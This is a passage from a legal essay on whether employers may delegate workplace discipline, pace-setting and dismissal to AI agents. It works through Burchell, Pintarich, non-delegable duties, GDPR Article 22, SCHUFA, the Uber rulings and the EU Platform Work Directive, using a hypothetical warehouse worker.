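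The burden of proof makes this worse for the employer. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *British Telecommunications PLC v Daniels*, the judge pointed out that many tribunals misquote *Burchell*. Since 1980 employers have not had to prove that their grounds and investigation were reasonable, but they must still prove their reason for dismissing, and that reason is missing when no person has considered the case. A company can easily avoid this argument by having a manager read the evidence, hear the cashier and make up their own mind.

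### Just cause

Most American workers have no comparable protection, but union agreements usually allow discipline only for "just cause". The agreements rarely define the phrase, so arbitrators, private judges whom the company and union choose together, decide what it means. Many use seven questions that one arbitrator, Carroll Daugherty, set out in the *Enterprise Wire* case of 1966. Did the worker know the rule and the likely penalty? Is the rule reasonable? Did the company investigate before it punished, was the investigation fair, and did it produce substantial proof? Does the company apply the rule evenly, and does the penalty fit the offence and the worker's record?

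An AI agent should be good at treating workers evenly, since it has no friends among them. It may choose penalties badly if it applies the same rule to a worker with twenty clean years and one in their second month. Daugherty also wrote that a higher, detached member of management must conscientiously act as judge in the investigation, which, read literally, requires a person. However, his questions do not bind other arbitrators, and some dislike them as too mechanical.

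The practical obstacle to delegating discipline to an AI agent may be the hearing, where the company normally has to prove just cause and the union can question whoever imposed the penalty. If the company's only witness is a manager who just pressed "confirm", the union's lawyer can easily show that the manager investigated nothing.

### Does a decision require a mind? *Pintarich*

None of these tests settles whether something that nobody thought about is a decision at all. The Federal Court of Australia faced that question in a tax case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

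Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest that he had asked it to cancel. A tax officer, Mr Celantano, typed some details into a computer template and did not read the resulting letter before it went out. The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43, a payout figure "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money and paid on time. The tax office later said it had not made a decision about the interest, and cancelled only part of it.

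All three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, said the lump sum would clear the whole debt, but two of them ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to cancel the interest needed a "mental process" in which someone reached that conclusion, and then some outward sign of it. The letter was the outward sign, but Mr Celantano had never considered whether to cancel the interest, partly because he wrongly thought he lacked the power. The tax office therefore had no decision to go back on. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such cases would be rare.

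Justice Kerr, dissenting, argued that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", because government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the act fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would see it as a decision. Otherwise, an official could disown a letter by testifying that it did not match his thoughts, though he would not be allowed to do so if he had dictated it and signed it without reading it. Justice Kerr also cited an earlier case, *Polo Enterprises v Shire of Broome*, in which a council received rival applications to hold polo on the same beach on the same day. By granting one, it had refused the other, even if nobody had considered the refusal.

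The dissent is more persuasive, at least for people who receive such letters. The majority's rule protected an agency that had used a machine carelessly, though it sounds like a safeguard against thoughtless machines. It also made the outcome depend on evidence that the recipient could not have had. Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* reports that the High Court declined to hear an appeal, so the ruling stood, and that the tax office endorsed the majority's reasoning.

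*Pintarich* does not bind private employers anywhere, and its template was very different from an AI agent. The case still matters to them because contract law and public law influence each other. Varuhas (2017), in *Judicial Review Beyond Administrative Law*, points out that the judges in *Braganza* openly applied principles of administrative law to contracts. A lawyer could try to carry over the mental-process requirement too, but in most countries it would conflict with the contract rules on promises, which depend on what the other side could reasonably understand. Pintarich tried to argue contract on appeal, but the judges held that he had raised it too late.

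### How Australia changed the rule

According to the *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills, a system needs express authority in legislation to make an administrative decision. The legislation must also identify, by position or title, a person with ultimate responsibility. It usually does this by treating the system's decision as that person's own.

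The most ambitious example is the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026), which became law in August. The NDIS pays for disabled people's support. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme may use computer programs even where the law calls for discretion, an evaluative judgement or "a state of mind". The chief executive must first publish a decision tree that lists circumstances a computer can identify objectively and the outcome that always follows. For example, the program might approve a cheap piece of equipment if it is on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan. Any case that does not match the tree goes to a person.

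Under this design, the chief executive still goes through the mental process, but only once, in advance, for a whole class of cases, and must be satisfied that the tree reflects how he or she would decide. Such a belief about a pattern would probably fail under *Burchell*, and it is enough here only because Parliament has said so.

Critics consider the law reckless. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a University of Technology Sydney submission to the Senate, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) wrote that they knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed discretion to be automated. They argued that discretion should generally not be automated unless the decision clearly benefits the person affected, because a human can judge an unusual case on its merits. They also objected that only the chief executive may replace a wrong automated decision, and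 that nobody can compel the chief executive to consider a request. In September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), which would set one mandatory framework for government systems. The bill would require human oversight and rights of review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), but the government is unlikely to support it.

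### Fairness without a mind

The Australian dispute rests on a disagreement about what procedures are for. On one view, a hearing, an investigation and a statement of reasons exist to prevent mistakes. If an AI agent collects the right facts, listens to the worker's side, follows a published rule and corrects its errors, the worker has had a fair process, just as a rota can be fair when the shifts rotate automatically. This view also holds that favouritism and grudges can influence managers, who may genuinely believe something for a bad reason.

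On the other view, the reasons for a decision must belong to someone who can be questioned about them. Mr Sullivan had to explain in court how he had reached his conclusion, and *Pintarich* depended on what Mr Celantano said he had and had not thought about. An AI agent will also answer, often fluently, when a lawyer asks why it acted. But it generates that answer afresh, and the answer may not match what produced the original output. The agent also loses nothing if its answer is false, whereas a manager who invents reasons risks their reputation and job, and prosecution if they do so under oath.

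Human testimony is a weaker guarantee than this suggests, because people sincerely misremember their own motives. A stronger argument for keeping a person is that someone must be able to recognise when a rule does not fit an unforeseen case, and answer for applying it anyway. This matters more for some powers than for others. A badly assigned packing shift is over in a day, and a judge can assess the whole rota from the records. But a finding that someone stole, or did not try, often depends on whose account is believed, and it follows that person to the next job.

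### Ana's dismissal

Suppose first that Ana's warehouse is in Britain, that she has worked there long enough to claim, and that the manager spent twenty seconds on her file. Low output is a question of capability rather than misconduct, so *Burchell* does not strictly apply. The Court of Appeal's similar test in *Alidair v Taylor* (1978) requires an honest belief, on reasonable grounds, that the worker is not up to the job.

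The manager could honestly say he believed three warnings meant Ana was a poor worker. But his grounds were weak, because the warnings had a single cause and nobody had looked for it. *Stuart* would not help the company, because it only had to ask Ana one question. The code of practice from Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, also tells employers to meet the worker before deciding, and a tribunal can add up to 25 per cent to compensation if the employer unreasonably ignores it. Ana would probably win without the tribunal having to decide whether an AI agent can believe anything.

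If Ana had told the AI agent about her hand, the company's position would be worse, because the explanation would have been in its own system. If she had told nobody, the company could argue that she should have spoken up. That might reduce her compensation, but it would not excuse a procedure that gave her no chance to explain.

Suppose instead that when Ana's score first drops, the AI agent asks her why, records the injury and holds back the warnings. After two months it sends the manager a file with her reply, a medical report and a list of the lighter jobs available. The manager reads it, talks to Ana and dismisses her. The tribunal might still find dismissal too harsh, but it could no longer fault the process, and the AI agent would have investigated better than many managers do. If the manager had approved the dismissal without reading the file, however good it was, the tribunal would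 have to ask whose belief the dismissal was based on.

In Germany, Ana is still employed until someone signs a notice on paper. Even with a signed notice, missing a uniform target of 100 items proves little about Ana, who is injured, because German workers have to perform only as well as they personally can. The Federal Labour Court accepted in 2003 that output about a third below average over a long period can suggest that a worker is holding back, but the worker may then explain the shortfall. Ana has only three weeks of low scores, and her injury is a good explanation for them.

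With a union agreement in the United States, she would probably get her job back, because the company punished her three times without ever investigating. Timing might be a problem, though, since these agreements set short deadlines for complaints and arbitrators often treat an unchallenged warning as established. An automated message that a worker ignores in the first week may count against her in the fourth.

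Ana's lawyer might use the majority's reasoning in *Pintarich* to argue that the three warnings were never decisions, because no person considered them, and that her file is therefore empty. This argument is risky for workers because the company could use it too. No person considered the 5 per cent raise that the AI agent promised Ana, so the company could argue that the promise was not a decision.

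## Which duties stay with the employer whoever or whatever carries them out?

The tests in *Braganza* and *Burchell* apply to powers, which an employer may choose whether to use. An employer also has duties, such as keeping its workers safe, and can breach those by doing nothing. Large employers have always had other people do this work for them. Judges have dealt with cases where those people do it badly through the non-delegable duty, which allows an employer to delegate the work but keeps the employer liable for how it is done.

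### How employers lost an excuse

Nicholas Farwell, an American train driver, lost a hand in an accident caused by a colleague who had set a switch wrongly. A passenger hurt in the same accident could have sued the railway for the colleague's carelessness, but the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Farwell's claim in *Farwell v. Boston & Worcester Railroad* (1842). The judges reasoned that people who take a job accept its ordinary risks, including careless colleagues, whom they can guard against as well as their employer can. Other American courts adopted this "fellow servant" rule, and British courts had a similar one called common employment.

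The fellow-servant rule allowed an owner to escape most liability by leaving the business to employees, so judges made exceptions. In *Corcoran v. Holbrook* (1875), the owners of a New York mill stayed away and left a general agent in charge, with power to buy supplies and to hire and fire. A mill hand sued over an unsafe elevator. The court held that the agent was more than a fellow worker because he was carrying out the owners' own duties, and that the owners could not escape those duties by staying away.

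The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took the same view in *Wilsons and Clyde Coal v English* (1938). Haulage machinery crushed a Scottish miner as he was leaving the mine at the end of his shift. The company replied that it had put a qualified manager in charge. Mining law kept unqualified owners out of technical management, so the company had little choice. Lord Macmillan accepted that such an owner must act through someone else, but held that the owner remains responsible however competent that person is. According to a teaching summary from Oxford University Press, the case established that employers must provide competent staff, adequate plant and materials, and a proper system of working. Lawyers later added a safe place to work.

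The Lords also held that a colleague's "casual departure from the system of working" did not breach the employer's own duty. This limit matters less now, because Parliament abolished common employment in 1948 and employers became vicariously liable for most careless acts by their staff. The non-delegable duty remained important for injuries caused by outsiders.

### When an outsider runs the work

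In *McDermid v. Nash Dredging and Reclamation Co. Ltd* (1987), a deckhand employed by Nash was badly hurt while working on another company's tug. The captain, who did not work for Nash, moved the tug before the deckhand had cleared the ropes. Nash lost in the House of Lords. Lord Brandon said that providing a safe system of work means both devising the system and operating it, and that an employer that fails at either cannot defend itself by showing that it chose a delegate it reasonably thought competent.

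Australian judges had already reached the same result. In *Anastasios Kondis v State Transport Authority* (1984), a railway worker bent down to pick something up under a hired crane, and a metal rod fell on him. The crane's operator worked for the hire company, but the High Court of Australia held the railway liable. Justice Mason said an employer must not only take care itself but also ensure that whoever does the work takes care.

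The most influential modern account comes from a case about a school. In the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. A contractor had supplied the teacher and the lifeguard, so the council was not vicariously liable for them. The judges held that the council could owe the girl a non-delegable duty, and sent the case back for a trial of the facts. Lord Sumption listed five features that such cases share:

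1. The injured person is especially vulnerable or depends on the defendant for protection.
2. An existing relationship puts that person in the defendant's custody, charge or care, and implies a positive duty to protect them.
3. The injured person has no control over how the defendant performs the duty, whether in person or through others.
4. The defendant has handed a third party a function that is an integral part of the duty, along with the control over the injured person that goes with it.
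5. The third party was careless in performing that function, and not in something incidental to it.

Employees don't have to prove that they meet this list, because Lord Sumption drew it partly from employment cases, where judges had long accepted the duty. But the list describes algorithmic management rather well. Ana depends on the company for a bearable pace, has no say in who or what sets it, and takes her orders from a system that an outside company designed. Lord Sumption also wrote that a defendant can be liable without controlling the place where the injury happens, and that control over the injured person is enough. An employer would therefore gain little by arguing that it cannot see inside its vendor's software.

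### What the name gets wrong

An employer may hand over the work of a "non-delegable" duty but still has to answer for the result. In the miner's case, the mine's owner had to delegate. The Supreme Court of Missouri called the name "somewhat misleading" in *Michael E. Conner v. Dale Ogletree and Scott Kidwell* (2018), because a company can act only through other people. In a 2024 case quoted in Foster's *Non-delegable duty and intentional torts* (2026), Australia's High Court said outright that the function is "delegable".

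The American rule has the same structure. Under section 7.06 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, someone required by contract or law to protect another person cannot avoid liability by delegating the job, whether or not the delegate is a legal agent. That would include delegating to an independent software vendor. A few acts, such as swearing an oath, must be done in person. Under a separate rule in section 3.04, a legal agent's performance of such an act doesn't count as the principal's. Managers who think safety work must also be done in person are confusing the two rules.

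The doctrine therefore determines who is liable, but doesn't limit which tasks an employer may give to an AI agent. A company doesn't breach a non-delegable duty just by letting software set the pace for 2,000 people, but it does if people get hurt because somebody was careless. Any outright ban on delegating a decision has to come from a statute or a contract.

Treating a duty as the employer's alone does not always help the worker. Michael Conner, a lineman in Missouri, asked his supervisor whether a power line was dead. The supervisor said it was without having properly checked, and the shock left Conner quadriplegic. He sued the supervisor and a colleague, but the judges held that their carelessness breached the employer's duty to provide a safe workplace and no separate duty of their own, so his claim failed. State law also protects employers who provide workers' compensation, a no-fault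 insurance scheme, from such lawsuits, so Conner was left with the insurance.

It is also unclear whether a machine can be a delegate at all. Edelman, a judge of Australia's High Court, defines a delegate in the chapter *Direct and Vicarious Liability of Corporations* (2023) as a person who acts for themself. An AI agent isn't a person, so on this definition a company that installs one has delegated nothing to it. The company has delegated to the vendor's engineers, who designed the system, and to its own managers, who are supposed to watch it. This doesn't improve the employer's legal position, but an injured worker's lawyer should look for carelessness among those people.

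### Pace, disability, equal treatment and pay

Lawyers apply the word "non-delegable" to many of an employer's duties, and it fits some better than others.

A safe pace of work is part of a safe system of work, so the employer's duty to provide one is non-delegable in the strict sense. In Britain, separate rules entitle most adults who work more than six hours a day to a twenty-minute rest break. In *Grange v Abellio London* (2016), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that organising work so that workers cannot take this break can amount to refusing it, even if they never ask for it. If an AI agent draws up a rota with no room for breaks, the employer is in breach however carefully it chose the agent.

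The duty to adjust work for disabled people is also the employer's own. Lord Sumption noted in *Woodland* that when a statute requires someone personally to do something positive, giving the work to others does not shift the responsibility. The duty to make reasonable adjustments under Britain's Equality Act 2010 fits that description. An employer is excused if it did not know of the disability and could not reasonably have been expected to know. But in *Gallop v Newport City Council* (2013), where a council had relied on occupational health advisers who said a worker was not disabled, the Court of Appeal held that an employer has to judge the facts for itself. A manager who accepts an AI agent's classification without looking at the facts would be making the same mistake. Ana may fall outside the Act, because a disability must normally last, or be likely to last, at least twelve months.

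Equal treatment is "non-delegable" only in a loose sense, because the law forbids employers to discriminate but does not make them guarantee that everyone around them behaves well. The Equality Act treats what employees do in the course of their work as done by the employer, unless the employer took all reasonable steps to prevent it. That defence covers acts by employees, and a program is not an employee. Under the instrument theory, the program's choices are the employer's own, so a company whose AI agent gives women worse shifts probably cannot use the defence, though it might have been able to if a human supervisor had drawn up the rota.

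Wages are a debt, so workers can collect them without proving that the employer was careless. Under the US Fair Labor Standards Act, an employer must pay for work that it "suffers or permits", which can include work it never requested but had reason to know about. If an AI agent messages hourly staff at home about tomorrow's tasks and they spend half an hour answering, the employer probably owes them for the time. A federal appeals court called the duty to keep accurate records of hours non-delegable in *Kuebel v. Black & Decker* (2011). An employer that blames its software would still owe the wages, though it might persuade a judge not to double the award if it acted in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

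### Who set Ana's pace?

Suppose now that Ana hurt her hand at work, in Britain. In March the AI agent set her target at 80 items an hour. The vendor's engineers had designed it to raise the target every week until one worker in ten fell behind, and by May the target had reached 100. Ana kept up by lifting faster, and strained the tendons in her hand. No manager had looked at the targets or compared them with the injury book. Ana sues the company for negligence.

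The system did choose the pace, but that gives the company no defence, because under the instrument theory the system's demand for 100 items an hour was the company's demand. If the company argues instead that the vendor set the pace by designing the system that way, *McDermid* is authority against it. Nash was held liable there even though it, too, had left the operation of the work to an outsider it had no particular reason to distrust.

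The company may also argue that it could not have known what the software would do, or could not have stepped in. Australian judges have heard much the same argument from labour-hire firms, which employ workers and send them to other companies' sites. In cases that Foster collects, such firms were liable for injuries under a system of work that they had not devised. They were liable even if they had checked the other company or had no chance to intervene, although that could affect how the two companies split the damages. A manager's absence does not excuse the company either, which is why the New York mill owners who never visited lost their case.

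A better argument for the company is that it merely bought a tool. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a piece of a metal tool broke off and flew into a worker's eye. The House of Lords held that the employer, which had bought the tool from a reputable supplier, was not liable for the manufacturer's carelessness. Parliament responded with the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969. If a third party's fault makes equipment defective and the defect injures a worker, the Act treats it as the employer's negligence too. The House of Lords later read "equipment" to include even a flagstone, but whether it includes software is unsettled. Ana's lawyer would do better to avoid the question. Unlike a hammer, this system tells 2,000 people what to do next and how quickly. It is part of how the company organises the work, so it falls under *McDermid* rather than *Davie*.

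Ana has not won yet, because somebody must have been at fault. The duty is strict only in that the company can be liable without any fault of its own. According to the leading judgment in the High Court of Australia's *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026), the holder of a non-delegable duty is liable only if it or its delegate failed to take reasonable care. The Australian law firm TurksLegal likewise writes in *The stringent nature of an employer's duty of care* that someone, not necessarily the employer, must have failed to take reasonable care. British workers usually cannot avoid this requirement by suing directly for a breach of safety regulations, since Parliament removed most such claims in 2013.

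A program cannot be careless, so Ana needs to identify people who were. The engineers may have been careless, because a target that rises until a tenth of the workforce fails will obviously strain some workers. The managers may have been too, because they could have asked the vendor how the targets worked, set a ceiling, or noticed sore hands in the injury book. Her lawyer might also argue that the company itself demanded 100 items an hour and that a reasonable employer would not have. Ana would then not have to identify a careless individual in an engineering team she has never met. Negligence is an objective standard, which favours this argument, but a judge would still consider what the company knew or should have known about the risk.

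Ana must also show what a careful employer would have done instead. In *Latimer v AEC* (1953), a worker fell on a factory floor left slippery by a flood. Lord Porter found that the worker had not shown that a reasonably careful employer would have closed the factory, and the claim failed. Ana's task is easier, since capping the target costs far less than closing a factory. Evidence that similar warehouses cap their targets, or rotate people between heavy and light jobs, would help her a good deal.

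Ana then has to connect the pace to her injury. Two old Missouri cases show how judges have decided this question. In *Cain v. Humes-Deal* (1932), a foreman refused to provide a light in a dark building, and a colleague struck the floor with a shovel and sent a nail into the plaintiff's eye. The employer won because the darkness had nothing to do with the colleague's blow. In *Kelso v. Ross Construction* (1935), a truck reversed into a man clearing rocks. Some drivers sounded their horns before reversing and others did not, so the employer could have foreseen and prevented the accident. Strained tendons after two months of faster lifting seem much closer to *Kelso*. The company might still show that Ana climbs at weekends, or that her hand ached before March. Its scanner log could settle part of this by showing when she began to slow down.

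If Ana had told the AI agent in April that her hand was sore, the company could hardly deny that it had been warned. But she would lose if the vendor had set the targets on medical advice, the company had capped them at 85 and reviewed injuries every week, and she had hurt her hand without any earlier sign of trouble. The non-delegable duty would not help her then, because nobody would have been careless.

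In the United States most of this argument would never reach a court. Workers' compensation would normally pay Ana's medical bills and part of her lost wages without proof of fault, so it would not matter that the system chose the pace. In return, she could not sue her employer. The Washington Supreme Court (2019) described a typical arrangement in the case of a construction worker knocked unconscious by a whipping concrete hose. His family could not sue his direct employer, which was immune, and sued the general contractor and others. *Non-delegable duties in workplace injuries* (Schwartz, 2019) explains that such claims attract Californian workers because they can seek full compensation from a third party but only limited benefits from their employer. Ana's equivalent would be a claim against the vendor.

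### Will judges keep to it?

The doctrine of non-delegable duties is arguably a shaky basis for protecting anyone. Lord Sumption conceded that English law has no single theory of when these duties arise, and wrote that the main problem was to stop the exception "eating up the rule" that people answer only for their own carelessness. Lawyers also disagree about what kind of liability it is. The Australian Treasury's *Non-Delegable Duties and Vicarious Liability* (2019) describes it as, at least in theory, the employer's primary liability for breaking its own duty. California's standard jury instruction, published by Justia as *CACI No. 3713. Nondelegable Duty*, quotes a description of the same rules as "rules of vicarious liability".

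Judges have refused to extend the non-delegable duty of care. The UK Supreme Court held in *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council* (2017) that a council owed no such duty to a child it had placed with abusive foster parents, although it found the council vicariously liable. In 2007 the High Court of Australia declined to impose one on a council whose contractor had left a footpath dangerous. In *Eylander v. Prologis* (2023), where a worker fell to his death while cleaning a warehouse roof, the Washington Supreme Court allowed the building's owner to delegate its duty of care to the qualified roofing contractor that employed him.

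None of these defendants, two councils and a building owner, employed the injured person. But the doctrine started in employment, and Australian judges still call an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work a "core instance" of it. Australian courts have recently widened liability. In *AA* the High Court extended non-delegable duties to deliberate crimes by a delegate, in that case a priest who abused a boy in 1969. The law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley (2026) reports that the court split five to two. Given this trend, courts are unlikely to release employers such as warehouse operators from responsibility for the speed of work.

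The law is less certain when an AI manager harms a worker's mind rather than their body. English judges accept that an employer's duty of care covers psychiatric injury, but in *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002) the Court of Appeal held that an employer may usually assume that staff can cope with the normal pressures of the job, unless it knows of a particular problem. A worker who breaks down under constant automated scoring will have to show that there were signs somebody should have noticed. That is harder when no person was watching, although a judge may decide that it was careless to have nobody watching.

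People who are not employees are in a weaker position. A temporary worker whom an agency employs can usually rely on the agency's duty, as the Australian labour-hire cases show. A self-employed courier who takes orders from an app has no employer, and would have to persuade a judge that the relationship gives rise to the duty. The courier could rely on Lord Sumption's features, since the app controls the courier's work and the courier has no say in how it does so. But the courier is an adult who can log off, unlike the ten-year-old in the swimming pool case. The safety rules in the EU's Platform Work Directive would not help a genuinely self-employed courier, because they cover only people who have an employment relationship or whom the law presumes to have one.

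## Which decisions do European and British laws reserve for people?

Unlike non-delegable duties, statutes can prevent an AI agent from taking a decision. The most important in the European Union are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Platform Work Directive and the AI Act. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament relaxed its rules on automated decisions in 2025. Of these laws, only the Platform Work Directive requires that a person always take certain decisions. It protects only people who work through a platform, such as couriers and drivers, so it doesn't cover Ana's warehouse.

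### The GDPR and solely automated decisions

The GDPR has governed the use of personal data across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes more than AI, so the article also covers a simple script that rejects every applicant without a driving licence.

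A dismissal ends a contract, so it has legal effects. A rejected applicant has no contract to lose, but the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a significant effect. Warnings, shift changes and low scores are harder to classify. Guidelines that the national data protection authorities adopted in 2018 mention decisions that deny someone a job opportunity or put them at a serious disadvantage. An AI agent doesn't do that by moving one of Ana's breaks, but it probably does by issuing her third warning in three months, because that automatically opens a dismissal file.

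The authorities and the EU's Court of Justice read the "right not to be subject" as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains, though the phrase could also mean that workers only have a right to object.

Despite the ban, an employer may let software decide alone if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Employers can seldom rely on consent, because the authorities doubt that staff can freely refuse their boss. They can rely on necessity more easily for hiring than for dismissal. The 2018 guidelines describe a popular business that receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically make a shortlist without automatic sifting. But even a large warehouse dismisses few enough people for a manager to look at each case.

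An employer that relies on necessity or consent must still let the worker get a person to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. These safeguards may come only after the decision, so a worker dismissed by a program may already have lost the job by the time they can contest it.

Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or union membership. Software may decide alone using such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Oddly, the company can try to rely on the ordinary exceptions if the AI agent has no information about Ana's injured hand, but must meet the stricter conditions if the agent records the injury and takes it into account, as a fair manager would. The company can avoid this problem by passing every case that involves a worker's health to a person.

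A worker can complain to the national authority, which can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. She can sue for compensation, including for distress, but must show that the breach harmed her. She can also demand meaningful information about how the system reached its decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a company must give an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that a complex formula is not enough. Whether a dismissed worker gets her job back depends on national employment law, not Article 22.

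### When a score counts as the decision

Employers can try to avoid Article 22 by having software recommend and a person decide. The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 with its *SCHUFA* ruling, which concerned a loan.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a low score for a woman who had applied for a loan, and the bank turned her down. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described its method in general terms but refused to reveal how much weight it gave each fact, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision, since SCHUFA only supplied the score. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor.

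The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the woman would have had no protection, because SCHUFA could have said that it took no decision, and the bank could not have explained a score that it had not calculated.

The ruling therefore extends Article 22 to some cases of primary reliance, in which a person takes part but the decision rests mainly on a system's output. Recruitment can work the same way. If a vendor scores applicants for hundreds of employers, and the employers interview only those who score above 80, the vendor's score may itself be the decision. The vendor may then be the one breaking the law if it decides for itself how and why it uses the applicants' data, but if it only follows the employer's instructions, the employer is responsible.

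It is less clear what *SCHUFA* means for a company that scores its own staff. The court wanted to close a gap in protection that arises when one company produces the score and another takes the decision, but Ana's employer does both. The company could argue that a court should look only at the dismissal and whether the manager really decided it. A worker's lawyer would reply that a score is no less decisive when it is produced in-house. The court also did not specify how much a manager must rely on a score to be "drawing strongly" on it. Records of how often managers depart from the system would help, but they would not settle the question, because managers who decide for themselves would also tend to agree with a system that was usually right.

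### Reviewers who hardly review

In April 2023, eight months before *SCHUFA*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on how much a person must be involved in a decision. Four Uber drivers had lost access to their accounts after Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that for three of the drivers, the human involvement was hardly more than symbolic.

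Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that nobody had heard the drivers, and that Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Uber therefore had to prove that the review was real. An employer that keeps no record of what its reviewers read, or of whether they ever disagree, may lose for lack of evidence even if the reviewers did their job.

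The manager who spent twenty seconds on Ana's file had the authority to refuse the dismissal. But the file left out her injury and nobody asked her about the low scores, so a court that followed the Amsterdam ruling would probably treat her dismissal as solely automated. The company could hardly argue that automating the decision was necessary, since it already pays a manager to look at such files.

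The same court ruled on two related cases that day. Six Uber drivers had asked how the company matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings, and drivers for the ride-hailing company Ola had made similar requests. The court ordered both companies to disclose personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated systems. It treated assigning rides and calculating prices as automated decisions that significantly affected drivers. Article 22 may therefore cover more than hiring and dismissal, at least where software determines what people earn.

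In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for automated management. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, which covered 2018 to 2022. The Dutch authority found that Uber's systems had blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, attributes the fine to the lack of any human intervention.

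Uber disputes this and has appealed. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company said it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason, so it gives little indication of how many drivers the systems blocked over the whole period. Whether Uber automated permanent deactivations is a question of fact for the courts. The EDPB says that Uber has since stopped the violations.

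### Has the EU reworded Article 22?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to reduce companies' compliance costs. The EU had not adopted the change by early December 2026, so the existing wording still applies.

The proposal would change the exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. At present, if a person could make the decision just as well, that is a reason to think that automating it was not necessary. Under the new wording, the fact that a person could have made the decision would no longer be enough to rule out necessity. Workers would keep the safeguards that apply after the decision, including the right to human intervention. Employers would thus find it easier to let software decide first and have a person review the decision later if the worker objects.

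Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute, a research body linked to the unions, in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the package's proposed rules to four workplace cases that workers or regulators had won. They concluded that Uber would be in a stronger position in the drivers' case, because it could argue that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with them. This seems right, although Uber would still have had to give the drivers a real chance to contest the result. The institute has an interest in the answer, but its reading follows from the text of the proposed rules.

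The study's second concern may matter more in practice. The GDPR lets people demand a copy of the data that a company holds on them, and the package would give employers more grounds to refuse, for example if a worker wants the data as evidence in an employment dispute. The Amsterdam drivers obtained important evidence through such requests. A worker who cannot find out how a decision was made will struggle to show that no person took part in it.

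The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, seems less keen on the change. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text in the Council had dropped the changes to Article 22. The Council announced in its *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on the package on 21 October. It still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, which was discussing the package in mid-November, according to Turki. Commissioner Michael McGrath said that simplification "does not mean deregulation", as quoted by Duball (2026) in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*.

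### Decisions that a human being must take

The 2024 Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, Human Rights Watch, 2026).

Under Article 10 of the directive, only "a human being" may restrict, suspend or terminate someone's account or contract, or take any other decision that harms them as much. There is no exception for necessity, consent or urgency, so a platform that wants to block a dangerous driver at three in the morning needs somebody on duty then. The directive's rules on human oversight and review also protect people who are genuinely self-employed, but its safety rules do not.

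The directive makes it harder for a platform to meet Article 10 with a clerk who approves every decision. The platform must employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to override its systems, and it may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. A reviewer who often disagrees with expensive software may worry about their own job, and other laws mostly don't address that worry. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how the systems' individual decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part.

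Article 11 covers what happens after a decision. Suppose Ana leaves the warehouse to deliver meals for an app, and the app suspends her account because her deliveries are slow. The platform must give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, and a contact person to discuss it with. If she asks for a review, the platform must give her a precise written answer within two weeks. If the suspension violated her rights, the platform must correct it, or compensate her adequately if it can't.

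Ana could also demand an explanation if the app's software offered her fewer jobs. But the software could make that decision without a person, unless the cut harmed her as much as a suspension would. Platforms and their workers will probably fight over which cuts are that harmful, because a platform can get rid of a courier by leaving the account open and sending almost no orders.

The directive also bars platforms' automated systems from processing information about a worker's emotional or psychological state, private conversations, or likely union activity. These limits and Article 10 make the directive the strictest of the European laws on automated management.

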